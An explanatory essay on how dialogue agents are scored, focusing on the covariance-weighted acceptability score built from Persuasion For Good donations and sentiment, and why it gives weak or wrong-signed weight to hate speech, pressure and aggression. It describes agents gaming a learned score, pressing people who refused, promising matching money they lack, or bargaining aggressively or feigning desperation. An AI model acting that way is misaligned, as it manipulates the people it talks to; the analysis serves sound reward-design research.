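# Politeness and safety as secondary objectives in scoring dialogue

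## Goals, attributes and scores in dialogue systems

A goal-oriented conversational agent is a computer program that talks with a person, in writing or by voice, to achieve a particular result, such as a train booking, a refund or a gift to charity. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these systems from chat-oriented ones, which aim to sustain an appropriate and stimulating conversation. Around 2000, a typical goal-oriented agent answered the telephone and spoke from templates. Developers now build these agents on large language models (programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more) and connect them to tools such as an airline's booking database.

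Developers of dialogue agents need a way to tell good conversations from bad ones. In practice they use a numerical score, which can include any measurable property of a conversation. The primary attribute measures success at the agent's goal, such as the amount donated. Any other property in the score, such as politeness or length, is a secondary attribute. *Towards a Progression-Aware Autonomous Dialogue Agent* (Sanders, Strzalkowski and colleagues, 2022) proposes an "acceptability score" that adds secondary attributes to the primary one, partly in the hope that an agent aiming for a high total will stay courteous and safe.

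Some attributes belong to a single reply and others only to the dialogue as a whole. A donation, for example, happens once, at the end. Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text, exists in every utterance, so Sanders and colleagues scored each utterance between −1 and 1 and used the average as a dialogue-level attribute. An average can hide a very negative utterance. If nineteen utterances score 0.5 and one scores −1, the average is 0.425, only slightly below the 0.5 it would be if all twenty scored 0.5. Fellows and colleagues describe another summary, the "sentiment swing" between a user's first and last message. They compare two conversations that both solved the user's problem in six turns, but the user's sentiment rose by 0.7 in one and hardly changed in the other.

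Grading thousands of conversations by hand is impractical, so researchers use classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Sanders and colleagues trained one on the words of people whom a persuader had asked for money, to detect whether each person stated an intention to donate. It was right 90% of the time on human test dialogues, and on 26 of 30 machine-generated ones that the researchers checked themselves. Vaguer categories are harder to classify. *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction* (Ultes and Maier, 2021) used a classifier that grades the quality of a dialogue from 1 to 5 at every turn. Averaged over the five grades, it identified the correct one 44% of the time, compared with 69% for humans on the same task. Most of its errors were off by one grade.

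A score can measure how well a dialogue system performs or serve as a reward for training it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number (the reward) and shifts towards the actions that led to high numbers. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called the policy. Training does not encourage the policy to develop qualities that the reward leaves out.

### Why success alone is a poor measure

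Sanders and colleagues describe a charity solicitation that goes very well until it turns out that the other person cannot afford to donate. Measured by dollars raised, the conversation is a failure, even though the person listened and showed interest, and it would be unreasonable to expect the solicitor to get money from someone who has none. Fellows and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an adviser solves a customer's problem but is rude about it. The customer leaves frustrated or angry, but a binary measure of task success counts the conversation as a success.

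Scoring the user's approval instead of task success does not help either. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three annotators, working blind and independently, rated 150 customer-service transcripts in which language-model agents dealt with simulated shoppers and air travellers. A separate, mostly automatic check determined whether the agent had done what the customer needed. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations rated as satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample. Satisfaction ratings therefore did not predict success, and ratings of respect, clarity and helpfulness did no better. The annotators were reading simulated conversations rather than seeking help themselves, so tone may have affected their ratings more than it would affect a real customer's. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Simulated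 users could be dissatisfied with fully completed tasks, and failed tasks could look complete.

If neither number is enough alone, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, which multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results. But dollars, turns and sentiment points are different units, so the attributes must first be made comparable.

### Standardising, covariance and correlation

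Take four invented dialogues from a charity campaign. Two ended with no donation and two with $2.

| Dialogue | Donation | Sentiment | Donation, standardised | Sentiment, standardised | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | $0 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | $2 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | $2 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Standardising an attribute means subtracting its mean from every value and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical distance of the values from their mean. Donations have mean $1 and standard deviation $1. Sentiment has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5, so the 0.9 of dialogue 4 becomes (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.4. Every standardised attribute has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a value of 1.4 is well above average whatever the original unit.

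Covariance measures whether two attributes move together. It is calculated by multiplying the two attributes' differences from their means for each dialogue, then averaging the products. The raw values give 0.3, but would give 30 if the donations were recorded in cents. The standardised values give (1.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.4) / 4 = 0.6 in either unit. This standardised covariance is Pearson's correlation, which runs from −1 (a falling straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a rising straight line).

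A correlation of 0.6 does not show why warm talk and donations go together. Warm talk may encourage people to donate, or people who have already decided to donate may talk more warmly. The pattern also doesn't hold in every case, since dialogue 2 was friendlier than dialogue 3 but raised nothing. For comparison, Bodhwani and colleagues computed rank correlations, which use ranks in place of raw values, between task success and five kinds of approval, including respect. All five were between -0.17 and 0.17.

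### PARADISE: weights from user satisfaction

Combining success with other measures is an old idea. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, set out a general method for telephone systems. Their formula is

Performance = α · N(κ) − (w₁ · N(c₁) + w₂ · N(c₂) + …)

Here κ (kappa) is task success, which measures how often the agent and the caller ended up with the right information, corrected for chance so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The c's are costs, such as the number of utterances or the number of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding. N stands for standardising. Users fill in a satisfaction survey after each call, and a multiple linear regression finds the weights α and w that bring the formula closest to the survey results.

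Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data on two train-timetable agents and sixteen callers. Agent A stopped to confirm each item ("Do you want to leave from Trento?"), while Agent B folded the check into its next question. The regression gave a weight of .40 for success and .78 for repairs. The number of utterances dropped out, in part because it carried nearly the same information as the number of repairs; the correlation between the two was 0.91. (Regression looks at all attributes together and can discount such overlap. A covariance looks at one pair at a time and cannot.)

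With those weights, anyone can compare the two agents' ways of repairing a misheard departure city. Agent A's way had a standardised success of .71 and a standardised repair cost of .72:

.40 × .71 − .78 × .72 = −0.28

Agent B's way had −.71 and −.94:

.40 × (−.71) − .78 × (−.94) = 0.45

So B scores higher, although it got the city right less often. The same happens over whole dialogues, where A has the higher task success but averages −.44 to B's .44, a difference that fell short of statistical significance. This is called compensation, because in a weighted sum enough of one attribute makes up for a lack of another. Compensation is tolerable for a timetable system, perhaps even right, since callers in the example plainly hated the repairs.

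Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, moved from evaluation to training. Her system, ELVIS, read people their email over the telephone. She objected to the simple rewards because satisfaction alone ignores whether the user completed the task, and the effort required varies with both the system and the task. Extra effort, such as constant confirmation, can also lower satisfaction without raising completion. So she fitted a PARADISE formula to 219 dialogues with 73 people and used its output as the reward at the end of each dialogue. In a test with six new users, the learned policy did significantly better than the random exploration that had produced the training data.

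The fitted weights were .27 for the user's own report of having completed the task, .54 for how well the system recognised speech, −.09 for interruptions by the user and .15 for rejections, when the system said it had not understood. The positive weight on rejections is odd because, read literally, it rewards an agent for failing to understand people. A likely explanation is that rejections overlap with the recognition score, which Walker computed partly from them. Still, nobody designing a reward by hand would have made that weight positive, so weights fitted to data need checking before anyone trains on them. The formula also explained only 39% of the variation in satisfaction, against 92% in the invented example.

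The weights also transfer poorly between systems. For TOOT, another spoken system, *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* reports weights of .33 for task success and −.14 for elapsed time, which the ELVIS formula does not include. Walker and colleagues themselves warned against applying a formula to other agents or tasks. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) adds that PARADISE could not distinguish between different groups of users. According to Fellows and colleagues, by 2021 PARADISE was used mostly as a baseline for newer methods.

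### Searching for the balance

There may be no single right set of weights. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, give the example of a virtual assistant whose user will put up with follow-up questions to get an accurate weather report, but not while driving and waiting for the next turn. Designers usually fix such trade-offs in advance by setting the reward by hand, which Yang and colleagues call tedious and prone to unintended consequences.

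Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the choice of weights less arbitrary. The usual reward in their field was 20 points for a successful dialogue minus 1 point per turn. They argued that if the success reward is too high, the agent learns to keep asking users to repeat themselves, because the reward for success outweighs the penalty for extra turns, and that if it is too low, the agent makes unsuitable suggestions before it has found out what the user wants.

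To avoid training a new policy for every balance, Ultes and colleagues trained one policy that takes the weights as an input, drawing new weights at random for each practice dialogue. They then tried nine balances on that policy. This took 3,000 training dialogues per domain, compared with 9,000 for separate policies. In all six domains, success rose with its weight and then levelled off, and the researchers picked a balance by hand near the point where the curve flattened. Finally, they trained fresh policies with the chosen rewards and compared them with policies trained on the customary 20 points for success. The chosen rewards ranged from 14 to 47 points for success, still with 1 point lost per turn.

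| Domain | Success, customary reward | Success, chosen reward | Turns, customary | Turns, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

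Success rose in five domains, most for laptops, where the user can set the most search criteria. It fell for Cambridge restaurants, the only domain where the researchers had chosen a success reward below 20. They attributed the drop to their selection procedure, because the shared policy had given a misleading picture of that domain. They said a minimum weight on success would have prevented the mistake. So the balance matters and differs between domains, at least with simulated users, the only kind in the experiment. No people were asked whether ten more successes in a hundred laptop searches are worth about one extra turn per conversation.

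Dialogue length is also easy to combine with success, since the two mostly did not conflict. When Ultes and Maier combined success with their estimated quality grade in the Cambridge restaurant domain, the two objectives conflicted. As the weight moved from all quality to all success, the success rate rose from 0.78 to 0.90 and the average grade fell from 2.58 to 1.96. The compromise they selected gave a success rate of 0.88 and an average grade of 2.34.

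Sanders and colleagues kept the weighted sum but weighted each secondary attribute in proportion to its covariance with the goal. They wrote that including sentiment in the score encourages the agent to be courteous and respectful, and that designers could add indicators of bias and hate speech "with minimal effort". Turns and repairs are easy to count, and a caller loses little if their weight is somewhat off. An insult is harder to detect, and it is far from clear that a larger donation should make up for one, so it remains an open question whether a designer can add respect as one more term in the sum.

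## How the acceptability score is built

Sanders and colleagues took the donation as the primary attribute and added every other attribute they had measured, so that a friendly conversation with someone who cannot afford to donate would still earn some credit. For a dialogue D, the acceptability score is

ACC(D) = prim(D) + Σᵢ Cov(prim, attrᵢ) · vᵢ(D)

Here prim(D) is the value of the primary attribute in dialogue D, and vᵢ(D) is the value of the i-th secondary attribute. Cov(prim, attrᵢ) is the covariance of that secondary attribute with the primary one over all the training dialogues, so it is the same for every dialogue scored. Σᵢ sums the products over all the secondary attributes.

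Because Sanders and colleagues standardised every attribute first, each covariance weight is a Pearson correlation. The donation itself has a weight of 1 because any variable correlates perfectly with itself. An attribute unrelated to donations gets a weight near 0 and has almost no effect on the score. An attribute that tends to be high when donations are low gets a negative weight.

### A friendly refusal, worked through

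In this invented dialogue, a persuader asks a persuadee for a donation and gets nothing, although both are unusually warm. The values and weights below are also invented, and the example includes only three of the attributes.

| Attribute | Standardised value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation (primary) | −0.8 | 1 | −0.80 |
| Persuadee's sentiment | +1.5 | 0.3 | +0.45 |
| Persuader's sentiment | +1.0 | 0.1 | +0.10 |
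| Acceptability score | | | −0.25 |

The weighted sum of standardised attributes averages 0 over the training dialogues, so a score of −0.25 is slightly below average. The donation alone would have given this dialogue −0.8. If the persuadee instead refuses curtly and the persuader replies just as curtly, so that both sentiments are −1.0, the score is −0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −1.2. The two dialogues' scores differ by 0.95, even though neither persuadee donated.

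This is a deliberate use of compensation. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the persuadee is short of money, so someone who could easily spare a dollar and politely declines gets the same −0.25 as someone who is broke.

### Persuasion For Good

The real numbers come from *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019), which recruited 1,285 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and collected 1,017 dialogues between them over two months. In each dialogue, a persuader tried to convince a persuadee to donate part of the task payment to Save the Children, an international charity. The study assigned these roles at random, gave persuaders tips on persuasion with sample sentences, and told persuadees only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns, both privately entered how much they wanted to give.

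The average donation was $0.35. Of the persuadees, 54% gave something, as did 42% of the persuaders, who were free to donate as well.

Before the conversation, each participant filled in a questionnaire that produced 23 scores. Five are for personality traits, such as agreeableness, six for moral concerns, such as care for others, ten for values, such as benevolence or power, and two for how the person makes decisions. A second questionnaire, after the conversation, asked for details such as age and income. The attributes that Sanders and colleagues list for their score do not include income, although it would be the natural way to identify people who cannot afford to give.

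Wang and colleagues also had 300 of the dialogues labelled sentence by sentence for ten persuasion strategies. Seven are appeals that use logic, emotion, the charity's credibility, a personal story, the persuader's own example, a small first request that prepares for a larger one, or practical information on how to donate. The other three are questions about the charity, the persuadee's opinion of it, and the persuadee's own life. Only practical information had a statistically significant link with donating, and Wang and colleagues point out that people who already meant to give may have asked how to do it.

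Of the 236 people in the labelled dialogues who agreed to donate, Wang and colleagues count 88 who gave nothing and 22 who gave less than they had said. (They print these as 43% and 11%, which would fit a total of about 200 rather than 236.) A stated intention to donate is thus an unreliable measure of donating, though researchers still use it. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) tests agents on 300 samples from Persuasion For Good, with no money involved. One language model plays the persuadee, and a language model judges the persuadee's intention to donate. The judge assesses each turn ten times, and the dialogue counts as a success if a majority of those assessments are "donate".

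Sanders and colleagues used actual donations but removed dialogues in which the persuadee had named an amount and given nothing. They also removed those with a recorded donation outside the permitted range of $0 to $2, which left 751 of the 1,017 dialogues. Removing the broken promises makes the data cleaner, but it probably also raises the weight on sentiment, because someone who warmly promises a dollar and then gives nothing shows positive sentiment without donating. It also leaves out a risk that real fundraisers face, since nobody can know during a conversation which promises people will keep.

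They then set aside 174 dialogues for testing and kept 577 for training. They calculated the means, standard deviations and covariances from the training dialogues and used the same values to score the test dialogues.

### From words to a sentiment score

Sanders and colleagues measured sentiment with a version of RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text. Other researchers had already trained this version to recognise the sentiment of tweets. It estimates the probabilities that an utterance is negative, neutral or positive. Sanders and colleagues multiplied these by −1, 0 and 1 respectively and added the results. For example, an utterance that is 10% likely to be negative, 30% neutral and 60% positive scores −0.1 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.5. An utterance scores 0 if it is certainly neutral or if it is equally likely to be negative or positive.

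A dialogue can score low even when everyone in it is polite. With a different, rule-based sentiment tool, Wang and colleagues found that emotional appeals contained more negative language than positive (average scores of 0.22 and 0.10), because persuaders described sad facts to arouse empathy. A persuader who talks about children in the Syrian war may well lower the dialogue's sentiment while being courteous.

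### Attributes that no reply can change

According to Sanders and colleagues, the training data have 52 attributes. These include the acceptability score and the primary attribute, which is the persuadee's donation, leaving 50 secondary attributes. Of these, 46 are questionnaire scores, 23 for each of the two speakers, and one is the persuader's donation. The last three are presumably averages of sentiment, perhaps one for each speaker and one for the whole dialogue.

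Of the 50 secondary attributes, 46 were fixed before the conversations began. Their weights are hard to find. Sanders and colleagues show the covariances in an appendix figure, without a table, and the instructions for their released code do not list them. Anyone who downloads Persuasion For Good can recompute them with that code.

Wang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each trait shifts the odds that a person donates. Four of the 23 traits had a significant positive link with donating.

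| Persuadee's trait | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 |
| Care for others | 0.38 |
| Rational decision-making | 0.25 |
| Benevolence | 0.18 |

A coefficient of 0.58 means that one more unit of agreeableness multiplies the odds of donating by about 1.8. Wang and colleagues' regression uses all 1,017 dialogues and predicts whether a person donated at all, whereas the covariances concern the amount, so its coefficients are not the covariance weights. But an agreeable persuadee very likely raises the acceptability score.

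Suppose we add agreeableness to the friendly refusal's score, with an invented weight of 0.15. If the persuadee is well above average in agreeableness, at +1.2, the score rises by 0.18 to −0.07. If the persuadee is equally far below average, it falls to −0.43, even though the two conversations could be identical word for word. This is a rather unfair way to grade persuaders, because part of the grade depends on whom they happened to talk to.

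The persuadee's traits, such as agreeableness, add the same amount to the exact score whichever reply the persuader picks, so they should not affect the choice between two replies in the same conversation. Only donations and sentiment can make a difference. But computing the exact score requires the questionnaires and the final donation, which an agent doesn't have during a conversation. It has to estimate the score from the text, which contains hints about personality. A reply that gets the persuadee to sound more agreeable could therefore raise the estimate even though the person has not changed.

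Of the 50 secondary attributes, 24 describe the persuader (23 traits and a donation). In the training data, the persuader was a person who had answered a questionnaire and could donate part of a payment. A program in that role has no questionnaire answers and no payment, so these attributes have no true value. The estimate may still reflect them. For example, if persuaders who donate tend to get more from their persuadees, a program could raise its estimate by offering to match a gift with money it doesn't have.

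### Estimating the score during a conversation

Sanders and colleagues call their estimator a progression function. It takes the conversation so far and estimates the acceptability score the dialogue will reach. They built it in two ways.

One way to score a conversation's acceptability is to compare it with groups of finished conversations. A sentence encoder turns each utterance into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and utterances with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Sanders and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all the utterances in a dialogue, weighting recent ones slightly more. At the setting they chose, the last utterance counts about 1.35 times as much as the first. They then used k-means, a standard algorithm, to sort the training dialogues into 21 clusters, and gave each cluster the average acceptability score of its members, leaving out the most extreme ones.

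A new conversation gets its own embedding at every turn, and the program measures its distance to the centre of each cluster. If dᵢ is the distance to cluster i, that cluster's share in the estimate is

shareᵢ = exp(1/dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(1/dⱼ)

The shares add up to 1, and the nearest clusters get the largest ones. The estimate is the average of the cluster scores, weighted by these shares. Suppose there are two clusters, one with a score of 1.0 at a distance of 0.5 and one with a score of −0.5 at a distance of 1. The shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the estimate is 0.73 × 1.0 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.60. The estimate rises as the conversation moves towards the higher-scoring cluster. Sanders and colleagues call this method unsupervised because the algorithm forms the clusters without using the scores.

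The other way is to train a model on the scores directly. Sanders and colleagues gave RoBERTa the text of each training dialogue and adjusted the model until its output came close to the acceptability score. They tried a smaller version, a larger version, and a larger version first trained to fill in missing words in dialogues from the Gutenberg Dialogue Dataset. That earlier training took about two weeks on two graphics processors. They held back 58 dialogues to decide when to stop training on the scores, which left only about 519 to train on.

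The team, which released its models under the name LACAI, describes the task as scoring a complete dialogue, but in use the same model has to score unfinished ones. Its early estimates are partly extrapolation, because a persuadee who has been friendly for six utterances and has not yet heard the request looks different from anyone in a finished dialogue.

### How accurate the estimates are

Sanders and colleagues trained each kind of model 33 times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true scores, on the 174 test dialogues. They also fitted a straight line to the estimates over each dialogue and checked whether its slope correlated with the true score. A good progression function should rise in dialogues that end well and fall in those that end badly.

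| Model | Mean absolute error | Correlation of slope with true score |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa, larger, with dialogue practice | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The trained models clearly beat the clusters, but an average error of 0.95 may not be good in absolute terms. LACAI gives the typical range of the predicted score as −3 to 3, so the error covers about a sixth of that range. In the invented example above, 0.95 was the whole difference in score between a warm refusal and a curt one. A correlation of 0.57 means the slope accounts for about a third of the variation in the true scores (0.57² = 0.32).

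Sanders and colleagues do not report the error of a model that always predicts the average, which would be a useful comparison. Donations offer a rough substitute. They are standardised to have a standard deviation of 1, and the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean never exceeds their standard deviation, so always guessing the average donation would give an average error of at most 1 on the training data. The cluster method mixes averages with other averages, so its estimates should stay fairly close to the middle, yet its error was 1.37. This is probably because the acceptability score varies a good deal more than donations do. If so, the 50 secondary attributes together make up a large part of the score. Most of them are questionnaire answers that never appear in the text, so some of the error probably cannot be removed by training.

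Two graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher from the laboratory rated every sentence in twelve randomly chosen test dialogues. A sentence got 1 if it moved the conversation towards the goal, −1 if it moved it away and 0 if it did neither. Once the ratings were combined for each of the 244 utterances, agreement between the annotators was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding up the ratings from the start of a dialogue gives a curve that rises and falls with its progress, and Sanders and colleagues compared this curve with the progression function in several ways.

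| Model | Level at each utterance | Change at each utterance | Slope over the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| RoBERTa, larger, with dialogue practice | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

All of these are correlations with the annotators' curves, averaged over the three annotators. The clusters practically fail this test. In *Towards a Proper Evaluation of Automated Conversational Systems*, Sanders, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) reasonably call the best model's 0.48 a moderate correlation with human judgement, but it varied between annotators, at 0.49, 0.37 and 0.59. The correlations for whole dialogues were not statistically significant for any annotator, which is unsurprising with only twelve dialogues.

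The middle column is the most relevant for an agent choosing its next reply, because it shows whether the estimate moves in the right direction after a single utterance. The best model reached only 0.24 in that column. An agent can reduce the problem by simulating a few further utterances before comparing its options. In simulated conversations, this raised both sentiment and the share of persuadees who pledged to donate.

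Sanders and colleagues also print two dialogues in which the best model disagreed with several annotators. In one, the persuadee refuses in eight consecutive replies, and the persuader is still asking for 10 cents at the end. In the other, the persuadee says "No thank you" three times. The persuader remarks that someone at a computer probably has quite a bit of money, then asks how the persuadee would feel if it were their own children. The persuadee eventually writes, "If it makes you happy, go ahead and take .50", which is more than the average donation. Sanders and colleagues side with the model in both cases, because its estimate fell in one dialogue and stayed negative in the other while the persuadee kept refusing. But the annotators were rating progress towards a donation, so neither their curves nor the model's agreement with them shows whether it was acceptable to keep pressing someone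 who had refused.

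## What the covariance weights do to politeness and safety

Sanders and colleagues used sentiment as their only measure of politeness and suggested adding indicators of bias and hate speech as an easy extension, to "help the system remain safe to use". The extension is easy to program. A designer runs a hate-speech classifier over the training dialogues and treats its output like any other attribute. The weight comes from the data, so nobody has to decide how bad hate speech is.

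Whether the new term makes an agent safer depends on three conditions. Some training dialogues, but not all, must contain hate speech, because calculating a covariance requires variation. The covariance must be negative, so that hate speech lowers the score. And the penalty must outweigh anything the agent could gain by being hateful. These conditions, and the calculations that show when they fail, follow from the formula and are not findings of Sanders and colleagues, who did not try a hate-speech indicator.

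### Each term is a guess at the donation

The simplest way to guess a dialogue's standardised donation from one of its standardised attributes, v, is to multiply v by a constant, b. The average squared error of this guess over the training dialogues is 1 − 2br + b², where r is the correlation between the attribute and donations. The error is smallest when b = r, so the best guess of this form is r · v.

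Each secondary attribute adds to the acceptability score the donation that a one-variable regression would predict from that attribute, measured in standard deviations above average. In the friendly refusal, the persuadee's sentiment of +1.5, multiplied by its weight of 0.3, added 0.45. The acceptability score is therefore the actual donation plus 50 separate predictions of it, each based on one attribute alone.

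For a yes-or-no indicator, the regression predicts the average donation of the flagged dialogues when there is a flag and that of the unflagged dialogues when there isn't. The penalty for a flag is the gap between these two averages. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of the training dialogues for hate speech, and their average donation was 0.5 standard deviations lower than that of the rest. The indicator's standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, and its correlation with donations is −0.5 × 0.14 = −0.07.

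| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dialogues | 2% | 98% |
| Average donation, standardised | −0.49 | 0.01 |
| Indicator, standardised | 7 | −0.14 |
| Indicator × weight of −0.07 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The weight for hate speech is −0.07, compared with 0.3 for sentiment, but a flagged dialogue is seven standard deviations above average on the hate speech indicator, so it loses 0.5. If hate speech were half as common, with the same gap between flagged and unflagged dialogues, the penalty would be about the same, because the weight would be smaller and the standardised value larger.

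A penalty of half a standard deviation is a weak deterrent, though. If the standard deviation of donations were 50 cents (an invented figure), the penalty would be worth 25 cents. Other things being equal, a hateful dialogue that raised 30 cents more than a civil one would get the higher score. So would a hateful dialogue with the same donation in which the persuadee sounded two standard deviations more cheerful, since 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which exceeds the 0.5 penalty. On average, flagged dialogues score 1.0 lower than unflagged ones, because they lose 0.5 through their lower donations and 0.5 through the indicator. But a dialogue in which the hateful remark raised the donation or left it unchanged loses only the 0.5 from the indicator.

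The penalty also has a ceiling. Donations can't be negative, so the average donation in flagged dialogues can't fall below the average in unflagged ones by more than the unflagged average itself. The average donation in Persuasion For Good was 35 cents, though this would shift somewhat once Sanders and colleagues had filtered the data. Even if every hateful dialogue in the training data had raised nothing, a yes/no indicator of hate speech would carry a penalty of roughly 35 cents. It is hard to imagine anyone deliberately choosing a penalty that small in a task where one persuadee can give $2.

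The sign of the weight is also unreliable. Two per cent of the 577 training dialogues is about 12. With so few flagged dialogues, the estimated gap in donations would typically miss the true gap by about 0.3 standard deviations. Even if hate speech lowered donations by half a standard deviation, its weight would come out positive in roughly one sample out of twenty, or one out of five with only three flagged dialogues.

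### Hate speech that never occurs in the data

If the classifier flags nothing in the training dialogues, the indicator is 0 in all of them. Its covariance with donations and its standard deviation are then both 0, so standardising it would mean dividing by zero. A program that avoids this error would most naturally give the attribute no weight, and an agent's score would not drop if it later produced hate speech.

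This is probably the case in Persuasion For Good, where paid strangers talked about a children's charity. Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, labelled the utterances in 296 of its dialogues using a theory of politeness based on "face", the public self-image that people want others to respect. One label covers attacks on the listener's wish to be valued, including doubts, criticism and plain disagreement. Persuaders' attacks of this kind made up only about 1% of the data. A typical example is "Do you really need all you have when they have nothing at all?", which is rude but much milder than hate speech.

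Cleaning the data makes the problem worse. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, collected 46,061 exchanges between people and chatbots and used them to train new chatbots. They first removed profanity, one-character responses and invalid inputs so that the new bots wouldn't pick up bad habits from the users, which left 45,179 exchanges. This is sensible when the model learns from the text, but it also deletes the examples that could have given profanity a covariance weight.

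A designer could write hateful dialogues and add them to the training data, but would also have to make up the donations that go with them. Those donations would determine the gap and therefore the penalty, so the designer would in effect be choosing the weight by hand, and the ceiling would still apply.

### Rudeness that costs nothing, and pressure that pays

Sometimes the data do give bad manners the right sign. In the dialogues that Dutt and colleagues labelled, attacks on the persuadee's wish to be valued made up 0.70% of the persuader's utterances when the persuadee agreed to donate and 2.65% when the persuadee did not. Compliments, empathy and other support made up 23% and 16%. An indicator of criticism would therefore get a negative weight and an indicator of support a positive one. (Part of this is probably reverse causation, since persuaders may get sharper after a refusal and thank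 people after a promise, but the signs are right in either case.)

Other kinds of discourtesy make almost no difference to the outcome. Dutt and colleagues also labelled impositions on the listener's freedom, which include requests and attempts to increase pressure. These made up 10.47% of the persuader's utterances in successful dialogues and 10.85% in unsuccessful ones. This small gap implies a weight close to zero, so a persuader could impose on people much more often while barely changing the score. An insult could also make no difference to the outcome, and so have a weight of zero, because someone may give to feed hungry children whatever they think of the person asking.

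Althoff, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2014), in *How to Ask for a Favor*, found something similar in a setting with real gifts. They studied 5,728 requests on Random Acts of Pizza, a forum where people ask strangers for a free pizza, and about a quarter of the requests succeeded. They measured 19 features of politeness, such as greetings, apologies, deference and hedging. Only gratitude was statistically significantly linked to success after they controlled for who was asking, when, and what else the request contained. They suspect that politeness matters little there because people come to the forum to ask for pizza, and a reader can ignore a request without offending anyone. That explanation is plausible, and it means a weight from the forum would be a poor guide to a fundraiser's telephone call, where the other person has to say no out loud.

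If bad conduct brings in more money, its weight is positive. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) had language models bargain with each other and found that a model won substantially more often if it acted aggressively or pretended to be desperate. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now old, and people may react differently from a language model. Suppose a designer calculated covariance weights from negotiations like these, and aggressive dialogues did 0.3 standard deviations better than the rest. Each aggressive dialogue would get a bonus of 0.3 on top of its better deal, and an agent that maximised the score would be more aggressive with the indicator than without it.

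Persuasion For Good contains at least one dialogue that might earn such a bonus, in which a persuader kept pressing after three refusals and got 50 cents. An indicator of unequal treatment could also have a positive weight, because a fundraiser who is warmer towards people who sound wealthy may well raise more money.

Dutt and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the chance of a donation after each utterance, then ran a regression to see which kinds of utterance moved the estimate. The persuader's impositions had a small positive coefficient of 0.023, which they treat as an error by the model that needs further investigation. It may not be an error, since the label includes the plain request for money and few people donate before being asked. Dutt and colleagues noticed the sign because they had their own view of what it should be. A designer can and should check covariance weights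 in the same way and delete or reverse the objectionable ones, but the user's protection then comes entirely from the designer's judgement, not from the covariance.

### Counting the same thing twice

Each weight is calculated without accounting for the other attributes, so the score counts overlapping information more than once. If a designer adds an exact copy of an attribute, the copy has the same correlation with donations and gets the same weight. This doubles the attribute's influence even though the copy adds no new information.

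This may already affect sentiment in the original score if the attributes include an average for each speaker and another for the whole dialogue. In the friendly refusal, the two speakers' sentiments were +1.5 and +1.0, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. If the speakers' sentiments vary equally and are unrelated, and the dialogue's average lies halfway between them, the standardised dialogue average is (1.5 + 1.0) / √2 = 1.77 and its weight is (0.3 + 0.1) / √2 = 0.28. The dialogue average therefore adds 1.77 × 0.28 = 0.50 to the score.

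| | Score with two sentiment attributes | Score with the dialogue average as well |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly refusal | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Curt refusal | −1.20 | −1.60 |

The friendly refusal moves from below average to above average because of an attribute that anyone could have worked out from the other two.

With safety indicators, duplication would at least change the score in the right direction. If a designer installs separate classifiers for hate speech, toxicity and insults, all three may flag the same 2% of dialogues, and the penalty in the worked example would then rise from 0.5 to 1.5. The larger penalty is better, but only by accident, and the penalty for an insult shouldn't depend on how many insult detectors the designer happened to find.

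### What the weights are good for

The weights are reasonable for their original purpose, which was to give some credit to good conversations that raise no money. If warm conversations usually raise more, a warm conversation that ends in refusal probably came closer to succeeding than a curt one, so it makes sense to add a prediction to the observed donation. This method also avoids having to tune 50 weights by hand.

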